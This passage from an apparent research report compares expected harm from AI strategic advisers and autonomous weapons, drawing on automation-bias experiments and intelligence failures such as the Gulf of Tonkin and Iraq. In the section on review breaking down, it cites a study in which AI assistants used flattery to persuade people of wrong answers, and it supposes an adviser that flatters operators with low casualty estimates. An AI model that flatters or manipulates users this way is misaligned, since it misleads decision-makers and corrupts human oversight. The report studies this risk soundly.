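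The traders in this simulation acted without human approval, so AI systems that act can share errors too. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents built on a common model, whose shared risk remains however many agents are added. Human review can protect against shared errors if the reviewers have information of their own, but an adviser removes that protection when it supplies all the information its users see.

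### Importance measures

Engineers use several *importance measures* to decide which parts of a complex system deserve the most attention. Davis, Denning and Saltos defined two in a report for the NRC. *Risk reduction worth* compares the present risk with the risk if a part worked perfectly, which helps engineers choose which improvements to make. *Risk achievement worth* compares the risk if the part failed with the present risk, which helps them identify the parts whose reliability matters most.

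These two measures give different results for the illustrative numbers. Suppose a country uses the weapon, the target adviser and the strategic adviser, and their total expected harm is 280 deaths a year. The table shows what happens if one system is always right or always wrong and nothing else changes.

| System | Total if always right | Risk reduction worth | Total if always wrong | Risk achievement worth |
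|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | 230 | 1.2 | 5,230 | 18.7 |
| Target adviser | 250 | 1.1 | 3,250 | 11.6 |
| Strategic adviser | 80 | 3.5 | 4,080 | 14.6 |

The strategic adviser ranks first by risk reduction worth because it contributes most of the present harm. The weapon ranks first by risk achievement worth because nobody can stop its errors from harming the people it attacks. It also ranks first by the *Birnbaum measure*, which PTC's *Reliability Importance Analysis* describes as the largest increase in risk when a component fails compared with when it works. That increase is 5,000 deaths for the weapon and 4,000 for the strategic adviser. In practice the difference would be larger, since ministers would soon stop listening to an adviser that was always wrong.

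Politecnico di Milano's *Importance Measures* (2025) similarly distinguishes between parts that contribute much to the risk and parts that are important for preventing failure. The NRC's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* warns that different measures give different insights, and notes that a panel of experts makes the final classification. People who rank advisers first and people who rank weapons first could therefore agree on every number but disagree about whether to rank systems by the harm they do now or the harm they would do if they failed completely.

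The ranking changes again if the weapon and the target adviser use the same image-recognition model. If a fault in that model makes both always wrong, the total rises to 8,200 deaths, about 29 times the present figure. The shared model then matters more than any of the three systems, but a list that ranked only weapons and advisers would omit it.

### Which factors can be measured

An organisation can count n from its own records. It can also measure e where the correct answer eventually becomes known, for instance by having inspectors check a sample of identified vehicles on the ground. At the strategic level the correct answer may never be known, as with the pre-emptive strikes that Müller and colleagues describe. AI also complicates testing. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the nuclear industry's methods assume engineers can list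 in advance the ways a system may fail, whereas language models work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that conceal their errors.

Researchers can measure u by giving people wrong advice in experiments, although it is uncertain how well the results apply to a cabinet. They can use past strikes to estimate h for a single strike. The death toll of a war that has not happened could be a few hundred or several million, and experts are likely to disagree widely about it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) asked nine specialists to estimate how AI would affect cyberattacks, and their answers varied much more for quantities, such as the damage per attack, than for probabilities.

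Some harms also have no common unit. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, covers ten areas of harm, from physical injury to damage to democratic norms, and asks how many deaths would be equivalent to systematic voter suppression. Counting only deaths keeps the four illustrative systems comparable, but it would show almost no harm from an adviser whose advice led to thousands of people wrongly losing their benefits.

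The hardest factor to measure is c, because it concerns what people would have done in a situation that never occurred. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, describes a closely related quantity, the probability that one observed event was a necessary cause of another. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show that data on how often events occur can generally only place this probability between an upper and a lower limit. Combining experimental and observational data narrows the gap.

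The share of decisions that match an algorithm's advice can greatly overstate its influence. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in a Wisconsin court of an algorithm that recommends whether to demand cash bail from people under arrest. The judge saw its recommendation in a randomly chosen set of cases. Decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of those cases and in 69.9% of the cases where the judge had not seen it. Seeing the recommendation did not change the rate of wrong decisions.

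These figures imply limits of the kind Tian and Pearl describe. The recommendation must have brought the judge into agreement with the algorithm in at least 5.6% of all cases, or about 7% of the 75.5% that matched. It could have done so in at most 30.1% of all cases, or 40% of those that matched, because the judge disagreed with the algorithm that often when deciding alone. Even before allowing for chance variation, a randomised trial with nearly 1,900 cases therefore leaves the algorithm's influence uncertain by a factor of more than five. The trial also measures the influence of all recommendations, not just the wrong ones. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, concludes that such tools have so far had modest effects at most on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

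Estimates of c for decisions to fight have to come from the history of intelligence failures and from expert judgement, because no government will randomly withhold war warnings from its cabinet, and there would be too few cases to learn much if one did. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), experts may give too much weight to a recent, high-profile failure or a much-discussed theoretical risk. Someone with a famous intelligence failure in mind could easily put c too high.

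Uncertainty about c as large as that in the Wisconsin trial could reverse the ranking. If c is between 0.01 and 0.05, the strategic adviser causes an average of 20 to 100 deaths a year, compared with 50 for the weapon. Narrowing that range through experience would take a very long time. When c is 0.1, the adviser causes one mistaken war every 500 years on average, and the chance of a century without one is about 82%. At the break-even point, it causes one every 2,000 years, and the chance is about 95%. Even a hundred peaceful years would therefore be weak evidence about which system was more dangerous.

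## How often people act on wrong advice

In experiments, even trained professionals often follow wrong advice, though the rates vary widely between studies. These studies tested students, cadets, caseworkers and physicians, but no ministers or generals.

Automation bias makes people more likely to follow wrong advice. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement. It affects net harm because it reduces the good an adviser does, whereas gross harm depends on how often people accept wrong outputs. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, also separate two forms of automation bias, citing a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues. People commit an *error of commission*, the only form that uptake covers, when they act on wrong advice, and an *error of omission* when they fail to act because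 the machine gave no alert.

### What an agreement rate leaves out

Two analysts can follow a system's recommendations equally often but differ greatly in uptake, the share of wrong recommendations they follow. Suppose a system gives 100 recommendations, of which ten are wrong. One analyst follows 86 right recommendations and four wrong ones, and the other follows 80 right ones and all ten wrong ones. Both follow 90% of the recommendations, but uptake is 0.4 for the first and 1 for the second.

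Harm as a share of all cases is just as hard to interpret, because it depends on how often the AI was wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which wrong AI advice led pathologists into error in 0.2% of observations. That would mean one in five wrong outputs misled a pathologist if the AI was wrong 1% of the time, but one in 50 if it was wrong 10% of the time.

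Many experiments record whether people change their minds, which is a different quantity again. Suppose someone must choose between two answers and would be right a fraction *a* of the time without help. When the advice is wrong, a person who started out right gives up the right answer with probability *s*. A person who started out wrong already agrees with the advice and, let us assume, keeps the same answer. Uptake is then

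u = (1 − a) + as

and the probability that the advice turns a right decision into a wrong one is

u × c = as

With a = 0.9 and s = 0.35, uptake is about 0.42 and the advice changes the decision 31.5% of the time, so counterfactual influence, c, is about 0.76. An experiment that counts switches from right to wrong answers therefore measures the product of uptake and counterfactual influence, which is the quantity used in the formula for expected harm.

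### Identifying aircraft with AI advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as their own military's or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, each participant identified partly hidden aircraft ten times, with seven or ten seconds each time. In most rounds, a decision aid then gave an answer, and participants could change their own. The researchers described the aid as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively trained or still in training. They also randomised whether the aid's answer was right.

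Participants changed their answers about 23% of the time. In rounds with AI advice, those with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that more knowledge corrects this. But their main measure counts every switch, including those that corrected a mistake, so it doesn't show how often people acted on wrong advice.

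Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants of similar age and education. This time they separated right from wrong AI advice and used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the earlier participants.

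The denominator for these percentages also appears to include trials in which the AI was right, so they don't measure how often people switched after wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, the researchers' statistical model predicts that cadets switched 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

The same problem affects Kahn and colleagues' finding on algorithm aversion. They report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. But their analysis seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. It covers 516 trials, and 236 cadets completing five easy rounds each, with AI advice in 44% of them, would produce about 519. A cadet who answered correctly, saw the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

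### Professionals given wrong advice

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits who help people apply for food stamps. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot, whose accuracy the researchers set at between 53% and 100%.

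The chatbot raised caseworkers' average accuracy from 49% to 70%, but its wrong suggestions lowered it. On the 35 questions for which some participants saw a wrong suggestion, caseworkers were right 38% of the time on their own, 73% with a correct suggestion, and 18.5% with a wrong one. Caseworkers said they followed the chatbot about 70% of the time, and they agreed with inaccurate chatbots about as often as with accurate ones. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04).

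Physicians did better at telling right advice from wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with citations and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases the physician was initially right and the model was wrong, and in 17 of those the physician gave up the right answer.

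Physicians gave up the right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one citation supported the model's answer, and in 2 of the 25 cases where they saw no such support. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomise how convincing the citations were. Physicians who had already accepted the wrong answer might also have read its citations more generously.

One can compare these studies by the share of right answers people lost when the advice was wrong, which is *s* in the formula above.

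| People tested | Right without advice | Right answers lost to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| West Point cadets | 77% | about 11% |
| Matched public | 52% | about 35% |
| Physicians in dermatology | 71% | 35% |
| Caseworkers, all 35 questions | 38% | about 51% |
| Caseworkers, easy questions | 75% | about 60% |

The first two rows are rough estimates because they divide the model's predictions by accuracy in the practice rounds, which had no time limit. Participants probably got fewer first answers right in the real rounds, so the true losses are probably higher. The caseworker rows compare people who saw wrong suggestions with people who saw none. Only four questions counted as easy.

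The differences may be due as much to the tasks as to the people. Cadets could check the advice against a picture, but the researchers had asked caseworkers not to look anything up. The public's practice answers were barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to follow an adviser.

Two other medical experiments compared wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, so they do not fit in the table. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others,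 a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered the score on each by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was presumably larger among those who read a wrong recommendation.

The other experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues, found the largest effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly and very experienced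 ones 45.5%.

### When human review makes decisions worse

People seem to cope less well with automation's failures when it recommends actions than when it only analyses information. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people understood the situation less well and performed worse when the automation failed. These losses became more likely once the automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. In the battlefield experiment by Rovira and colleagues, wrong recommendations likewise did far more damage than wrong information. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they think differ from simple ones in kind and not just in degree.

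A person and a machine together can also do worse than the better of the two alone. Gosciak and colleagues cite earlier research in which this tended to happen, and it happened in their own experiment, where caseworkers whose chatbots were 96–100% accurate scored 76%. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two randomised trials in which physicians who used a language model did not reliably outperform the model on its own.

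The caseworkers answered correctly despite a wrong suggestion from the chatbot 18.5% of the time, and incorrectly despite a right one 27.1% of the time. If the chatbot's error rate is e, their review corrects 0.185e of the answers and introduces errors into 0.271(1 − e) of them. At these rates, review is more accurate than always following the chatbot only if the chatbot is wrong more than about 59% of the time. Any chatbot worth using would be wrong less often than that, so human review would have made the final answers to these questions less accurate.

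Human reviewers could still reduce harm in decisions about force by stopping a few terrible recommendations, even if they also reject many sound ones. All mistakes counted equally in the caseworkers' test, but wrongly launching a strike may be far worse than wrongly holding back.

### How review breaks down

Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that decision support shapes a choice before a person considers it. If software summarising troop movements leaves out the evidence that they are an annual exercise, an official can check every line of the summary and find nothing wrong. Supplying the missing evidence may not be enough. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which people follow wrong advice even after opening the information that shows it is wrong.

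People are also less likely to question advice that fits what they already believe. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list this *confirmation bias* among the dangers of military decision support. In the expected-harm formula, it raises uptake but lowers counterfactual influence. A minister who already expects an invasion is more likely to accept a false warning, but is also more likely to have ordered the same response without it. Wrong advice may change the most decisions among undecided people.

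Checking takes time and effort. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people switched to the AI's answer about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which had shorter time limits and more heavily obscured aircraft. Because both changed together, we can't tell how much of the increase came from time pressure. Military reviewers may have even less time. According to early reports, which have since been disputed, operators in Gaza had only seconds for each target.

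The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data, and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are least likely to catch a machine's errors when a shift is ending, when they have several tasks at once, and when the system has usually been reliable.

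Making a system more reliable can make its remaining errors more dangerous, because users who trust it more are more likely to follow its wrong advice. Suppose engineers halve a system's error rate from 2% to 1%, and users then follow 60% of its errors instead of 40%. The share of outputs that are both wrong and followed falls from 0.8% to 0.6%, which is only a quarter, although the error rate fell by half. If users had followed more than 80% of the errors, the more accurate system would have done more harm.

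Language models can make advice more persuasive by discussing it with people. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with an AI assistant that argued for an assigned answer. Conversation was much more persuasive than simply stating the answer, and flattery was the assistants' strategy most strongly associated with success. Explanations may not protect people much. *AI Consilium* describes a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

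If a system also flatters users through its advice, for example by giving operators the low casualty estimates they would prefer, its errors would tend to match what users hope is true. This would strengthen confirmation bias.

People who rely on a system for months or years may also lose the skill they need to check it. An analyst who no longer assesses raw satellite images has less basis for doubting the system's interpretation of them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that this is a risk for the military but don't measure it, and experiments that last an hour are too short to detect it.

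### What makes people harder to mislead

The clearest protection against wrong advice is finding out quickly that it was wrong. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people had four conversations with an assistant before a fifth that tested their reliance on it. When they learned the right answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time, no less than the 38% for the right one.

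The evidence on training is mixed. Cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching on AI and decision-making may explain it, though they say they cannot prove this. Cadets may differ from other students in many ways, and within the study a stronger background in AI did not by itself predict resistance. The physicians in Pakistan followed planted errors despite their 20 hours of training, although the trial had no untrained group to compare them with. *Check the box!*, a study of automation bias in AI-based hiring, cites an earlier flight simulation in which people did better after researchers explained automation bias and encouraged them to verify the system. But *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that such measures, including training and prompts to verify, have had little success.

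*Check the box!* also cites flight-simulation research in which participants showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Crews were as prone to the bias as individuals, which is some reason to doubt that a group of ministers would catch an error that one minister missed. However, cabinet members who receive advice from different departments have more reason to disagree than a crew reading the same instruments.

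In several studies, experience made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but it did not always stop them. The very experienced radiologists still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* measured how far a fictitious AI misled people diagnosing ear infections, using an index on which values above 1 indicate automation bias. The index was 1.4 for medical students and 0.9 for physicians with at least 11 years' experience, so the most experienced group showed no automation bias on this measure.

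People who resist wrong advice may also resist right advice. The physicians in the dermatology study failed to adopt the model's right answer in about 36% of the cases where their own was wrong. Such refusals can be deadly. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

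### From the laboratory to the cabinet

Horowitz and Kahn chose a task for relatively junior personnel and leave elites to future research. They argue that the public can still be a reasonable guide to how leaders behave, partly because leaders don't have decades of experience with AI either. Kahn and colleagues describe their 2026 paper, which tested West Point cadets, as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Cadets are decades away from advising a president, and Kahn and colleagues call for tests on mid-career and senior officers.

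Leaders making high-level decisions should be less likely to act on wrong advice, because they usually have more than ten seconds and can ask other advisers and demand more evidence. Horowitz and Kahn note that earlier research found people more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes rise. Officers have also correctly disbelieved false nuclear alarms. Results from real workplaces can also be less alarming than those from laboratories. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in working clinics, where physicians who received a chatbot's assessment of a patient wrote notes almost indistinguishable from those of physicians who did not. This is evidence that the physicians did not copy the assessments wholesale, but it does not show what happened when an assessment was wrong.

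Other features should make people act on wrong advice more often. A cabinet can rarely check a forecast of an enemy's intentions the way a cadet can check the shape of a wing. It also doesn't get prompt feedback, which puts it closer to the people who kept believing an assistant that was always wrong. Researchers also plant errors far more often than a working system should make them (in 30% of the later mammograms and half of the Pakistani cases), and users who rarely see a mistake have less reason to look for one.

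In the illustrative comparison between the strategic adviser and the autonomous weapon, the two would do equal harm if one wrong warning in 200 changed a government's decision and the other numbers stayed the same. Wrong advice changed about one in 12 of the cadets' answers, so ministers would have to be misled about 17 times less often than the cadets for the adviser to do no more harm than the weapon. That is quite possible, because going to war takes the agreement of many people, while a cadet could change an answer with one click.

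## Intelligence failures and the wars that followed

Governments have gone to war on wrong advice from human analysts. Historians and official inquiries have studied some of these failures in detail, and the cases are the closest evidence available on how much harm wrong advice can do at the strategic level. They are only an analogy for AI advice, however. They can help estimate the uptake, counterfactual influence and severity in the expected-harm formula, but not the error rate, because analysts misreading a radio message in 1964 is not evidence of how often an AI model would misread one.

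### The Gulf of Tonkin, 1964

On 2 August 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the USS Maddox, an American destroyer, in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two days later the Maddox and a second destroyer, the Turner Joy, reported another attack, but it never happened. President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam in response, and Congress passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which let the president use force in Southeast Asia. Hanyok's *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, a history that the US National Security Agency (NSA) declassified in 2005, reconstructs how signals intelligence made the second attack look real.

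The mistake began when a Marine listening post at Phu Bai, in South Vietnam, intercepted a genuine order for three North Vietnamese boats to "make ready for military operations". The intercept named no target, and the Vietnamese phrase could also mean a long journey. The Marines still sent an urgent warning of a possible attack on the destroyers. A Navy listening post in the Philippines read the same message as an order to refuel a damaged boat. It sent its report at a lower priority, about two hours after the destroyers had stopped firing.

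The destroyers' crews now expected an attack. That night, in heavy seas, contacts appeared and vanished on their radar. The Turner Joy fired more than 300 rounds, and the ships swerved to avoid over two dozen supposed torpedoes. Their officers eventually realised that the sonar was picking up the noise of the ships' own propellers. Pilots overhead saw no enemy boats. Captain John Herrick, the commander at the scene, reported that the action "leaves many doubts". At almost the moment the destroyers opened fire, Phu Bai had sent another report that North Vietnam was preparing to tow its two damaged torpedo boats home. The original warning had included one of these boats.

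That afternoon the NSA issued a translation of what appeared to be North Vietnam's own account of the battle, in which it shot down two planes and lost two ships. The agency had merged two separate messages. In the Navy's version, the North Vietnamese had "sacrificed two comrades", not two ships, and the words probably referred to the fighting on 2 August. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, and the military chiefs relied on five pieces of evidence that an attack had occurred, two of which came from the NSA's translation.

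Hanyok counted 59 intelligence reports relevant to the supposed attack. The NSA's official chronology used six of them, all of which could suggest hostile intent. For years, the agency relied solely on this chronology to answer congressional inquiries. Hanyok found no evidence that politicians had ordered the selection. The staff seem to have believed in the attack and explained away whatever contradicted it, but Hanyok still calls their later summaries "deliberately skewed". In the NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), the agency's policy director disputed parts of this history but found its case against a second attack convincing.

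The war that followed killed more than 58,000 Americans. Estimates of Vietnamese deaths vary widely. A 1995 demographic study by Hirschman, Preston and Loi put them at between 791,000 and 1,141,000 for 1965–75. A 2008 study by Obermeyer, Murray and Gakidou estimated 3.8 million violent war deaths, but over a much longer period.

How much of this harm the false report caused depends on which decision one considers. Hanyok finds it difficult to imagine the air strikes of 5 August without the signals intelligence, and another internal NSA account describes that intelligence as the main basis for Johnson's approach to Congress. However, Johnson had approved the strikes by 2 p.m. in Washington, after the Marines' original warning arrived that morning but about half an hour before the NSA issued the merged translation. The translation therefore can't have prompted the order, though it may have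 kept Herrick's doubts from stopping it.

The false report's influence on the wider war is less clear. A State Department official had already drafted the resolution in June, but Johnson had held it back because he feared looking immoderate before the November election. The sustained bombing of North Vietnam began only after an attack on an American base at Pleiku in February 1965.

A similar incident in September 1964 suggests false alarms did not always lead to retaliation. Two other destroyers fired almost 300 rounds at radar contacts in the Gulf, and the military drew up plans for another strike. Searchers found no debris, and Johnson did not retaliate. Perhaps Johnson, who now had the resolution, no longer needed an incident. But the intercepts were also different this time, showing North Vietnam staying on the defensive. The two incidents alone cannot show which difference mattered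 more.

Even if the false report had only a small influence on the wider war, it would have done very great harm. If there was a 1% chance that the United States would have stayed out without the report, and the war killed a million people, the expected harm from the report was 10,000 deaths.

### The estimate of Iraq's weapons, 2002

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles of these weapons and no revived nuclear programme. According to *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004), the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that the estimate's main judgments were either overstated or unsupported by the underlying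 reports. The presidential WMD Commission (2005), led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, found that the agencies were "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons.

The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq traces the claim about mobile biological weapons factories largely to an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named "Curveball". A foreign intelligence service questioned him but would not give American officers direct access. The Defense Department's human-intelligence service circulated almost 100 of his reports without trying to check his reliability, because it saw itself as only a "conduit". When satellite images showed a wall across a route that the mobile factories supposedly used, analysts speculated that Iraq had built it to deceive them.

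The warnings attached to Curveball's claims then disappeared over two years. In December 2000, a report attributed the claims to "a single source" and said that the agencies could not confirm whether Iraq had produced biological agents. By October 2001, a CIA centre had judged that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three such agents. The 2002 estimate stated that Iraq had biological weapons and attributed its judgment on mobile factories to "multiple sensitive sources". These were Curveball and three others, who had each supplied one report. The Defense Department had issued a notice in May 2002 that one of the other three was a fabricator, but nobody had recalled that source's report.

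The estimate's summary was more confident than its full text because officials dropped phrases such as "we assess" while matching the summary to a public paper on the same subject. The full estimate was 90 pages long, and The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators had read beyond the summary. The president's briefings were even shorter, and their headlines were sometimes more alarming than the text beneath them. Repeated briefings could also make one source look like several.

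Most US agencies agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but they disagreed about the evidence. The CIA relied on Iraq's attempts to buy aluminium tubes, which it thought were for enriching uranium. The Department of Energy thought the tubes were for something else, but accepted the same conclusion because of Iraq's other purchases. The estimate reported that "most agencies" believed in a revived programme, which concealed this disagreement. Agreement between countries was also weaker evidence than it looked. Allied services had shared reports without revealing their sources, so several services could confirm a claim that came from one person.

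Doubts about Curveball did not reach the people who needed to know about them. In the autumn of 2002, the foreign intelligence service's representative told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator. According to the WMD Commission, the chief thought this was "no big deal" and assumed that the agencies had other evidence. Secretary of State Colin Powell spent long meetings trying to remove weak claims from his speech to the UN Security Council, but nobody told him about the doubts, and he used Curveball's account in February 2003. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004, more than a year after the invasion.

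Britain's Iraq Inquiry, chaired by John Chilcot, concluded in 2016 that the government had presented the threat from Iraq's weapons with unjustified certainty. The New Daily's *Britain went to war ‘on flawed intelligence’* (2016) reports that Chilcot also thought the Joint Intelligence Committee should have made clear to Tony Blair, then prime minister, that the evidence was not "beyond doubt".

MPR News' *Iraq inquiry chief* (2016) puts the death toll by 2009 at 179 British troops, almost 4,500 American personnel and more than 100,000 Iraqis. Estimates from surveys of Iraqi households differ by a factor of four. The Iraq Family Health Survey estimated 151,000 violent deaths by June 2006, while Burnham and colleagues, in The Lancet, estimated about 600,000 over almost the same period. Other researchers have strongly criticised the methods behind the higher figure.

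### Would the United States have invaded Iraq anyway?

The estimate was wrong, but it did not cause the invasion if American leaders had already decided on war. Paul Pillar, who coordinated American intelligence assessments on the Middle East from 2000 to 2005, argued in *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq*, a 2006 Foreign Affairs article, that they had. He wrote that the administration wanted to shake up the region's politics and used intelligence selectively to justify its decision. The agencies had also correctly warned that an occupation would be long and difficult, but the warning had little effect on policy.

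Some of the chronology supports this view. The White House asked for a public paper on Iraq's weapons in May 2002, four months before a senator requested the intelligence estimate. The National Security Archive makes the same argument in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, and The Nation's *WMD Report Whacks CIA* claims that President George W. Bush never read the estimate. Officials also claimed more than their advisers did. Crail's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* reports that a later Senate report found several of the administration's specific claims about Iraq's weapons were not supported by the intelligence available at the time.

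But senior policymakers had been receiving Curveball's claims since the spring of 2000, so earlier versions of the same mistake could have influenced them well before the October 2002 estimate.

The political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied the failure in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), also doubted that better intelligence would have changed the policy, but for partly different reasons. He thought the analysts' conclusion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction was plausible given its past behaviour, and pointed out that intelligence services in countries opposed to the war had reached it too. More careful work would probably have made the analysts less certain without leading them to conclude that Iraq had none. A more cautious estimate could easily have been enough for leaders who already favoured war.

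Inquiries did not settle whether politicians had influenced the analysts. Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) found that the change in assessments before the war suggested undue influence but did not prove it. The WMD Commission found no case in which analysts had changed a judgment under political pressure. The intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia, a post Pillar then held, told the commission about a "zeitgeist" of official attention to Iraq's weapons, but did not see how analysts could have reached a different conclusion from their evidence. The commission had no authority to examine how leaders used the intelligence, so its finding does not address Pillar's main argument.

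The best evidence that the estimate mattered concerns Congress, which the administration had to persuade. Congress voted to authorise force less than two weeks after the estimate appeared. Karl Rove, Bush's political adviser, later wrote in a memoir that the war would probably not have happened without the supposed weapons, because Congress was unlikely to have supported it. Bush and Blair have said that removing Saddam Hussein was right despite the missing weapons, but leaders have a motive to defend a war they began.

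Pillar's view implies that the intelligence had almost no counterfactual influence on the president's own decision, but its influence on whether the war happened could still have been substantial. Suppose, for illustration, that Bush would have sought war with a probability of 0.9 even if the agencies had reported that Iraq had no such weapons, and that Congress would then have approved it with a probability of 0.7. The chance of war anyway would have been 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so counterfactual influence would have been 0.37. Wrong advice can matter even when a leader has almost decided, if someone else must also agree and their agreement depends on that advice.

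Jervis's argument shows that the result also depends on what would have replaced the wrong advice. Congress might have voted against the war after an accurate report that Iraq had no weapons, but it might still have approved the war after a report that Iraq probably had some. If the more cautious report was the realistic alternative, the wrong advice's counterfactual influence might have been only 0.05.

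If there were 150,000 to 600,000 violent deaths and the advice had a counterfactual influence of 0.05 to 0.37, it would be responsible for 7,500 to 222,000 of them. Even the lower figure is about 26 times the 290 deaths when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. This shows how severe the harm from wrong strategic advice can be, but not whether advice has the higher expected harm.

### Israel in 1973 and the warnings it discounted

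Advice can also wrongly persuade leaders that they are safe. On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, which had begun to mobilise its reserves only that morning. Israeli military intelligence had believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had long-range aircraft that could strike Israeli airfields, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. This theory, which became known as "the conception", had once described Egyptian policy fairly well, but President Anwar Sadat had since decided to fight without the aircraft.

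Israel had plenty of evidence that the theory was out of date. King Hussein of Jordan warned Prime Minister Golda Meir in late September. In early October, a junior intelligence officer, Binyamin Siman-Tov, wrote two reports arguing that an Egyptian military exercise was a cover for war, but a superior did not pass them on. Military intelligence still rated war as unlikely the day before it began. More than 2,600 Israelis died, and estimates of Egyptian and Syrian deaths range from about 8,000 to 18,500.

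The Agranat Commission, an official inquiry led by the president of Israel's Supreme Court, Shimon Agranat, reported in 1974 that military intelligence had received ample warning but had clung to the conception. It blamed the intelligence chief and the military chief of staff, among others, and recommended that Israel stop relying on one organisation for its national assessments. It did not hold Meir or the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, directly responsible, which many Israelis thought too lenient.

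The Israeli cabinet received a reassuring assessment that was wrong, and ministers mostly accepted it. Uptake of the advice was therefore high, even though analysts had disregarded correct warnings. The assessment was responsible for only some of the deaths. A correct one would have given Israel more time to mobilise, but Egypt and Syria might well have attacked anyway.

Richard Betts, an American political scientist, argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that intelligence failures are inevitable. Evidence about an enemy's intentions is usually ambiguous, and people interpret it through what they already believe. Betts thought that decision-makers most often make the most crucial mistakes, because they are busy and committed to a policy. Analysts sometimes make them, and the people who collect information seldom do.

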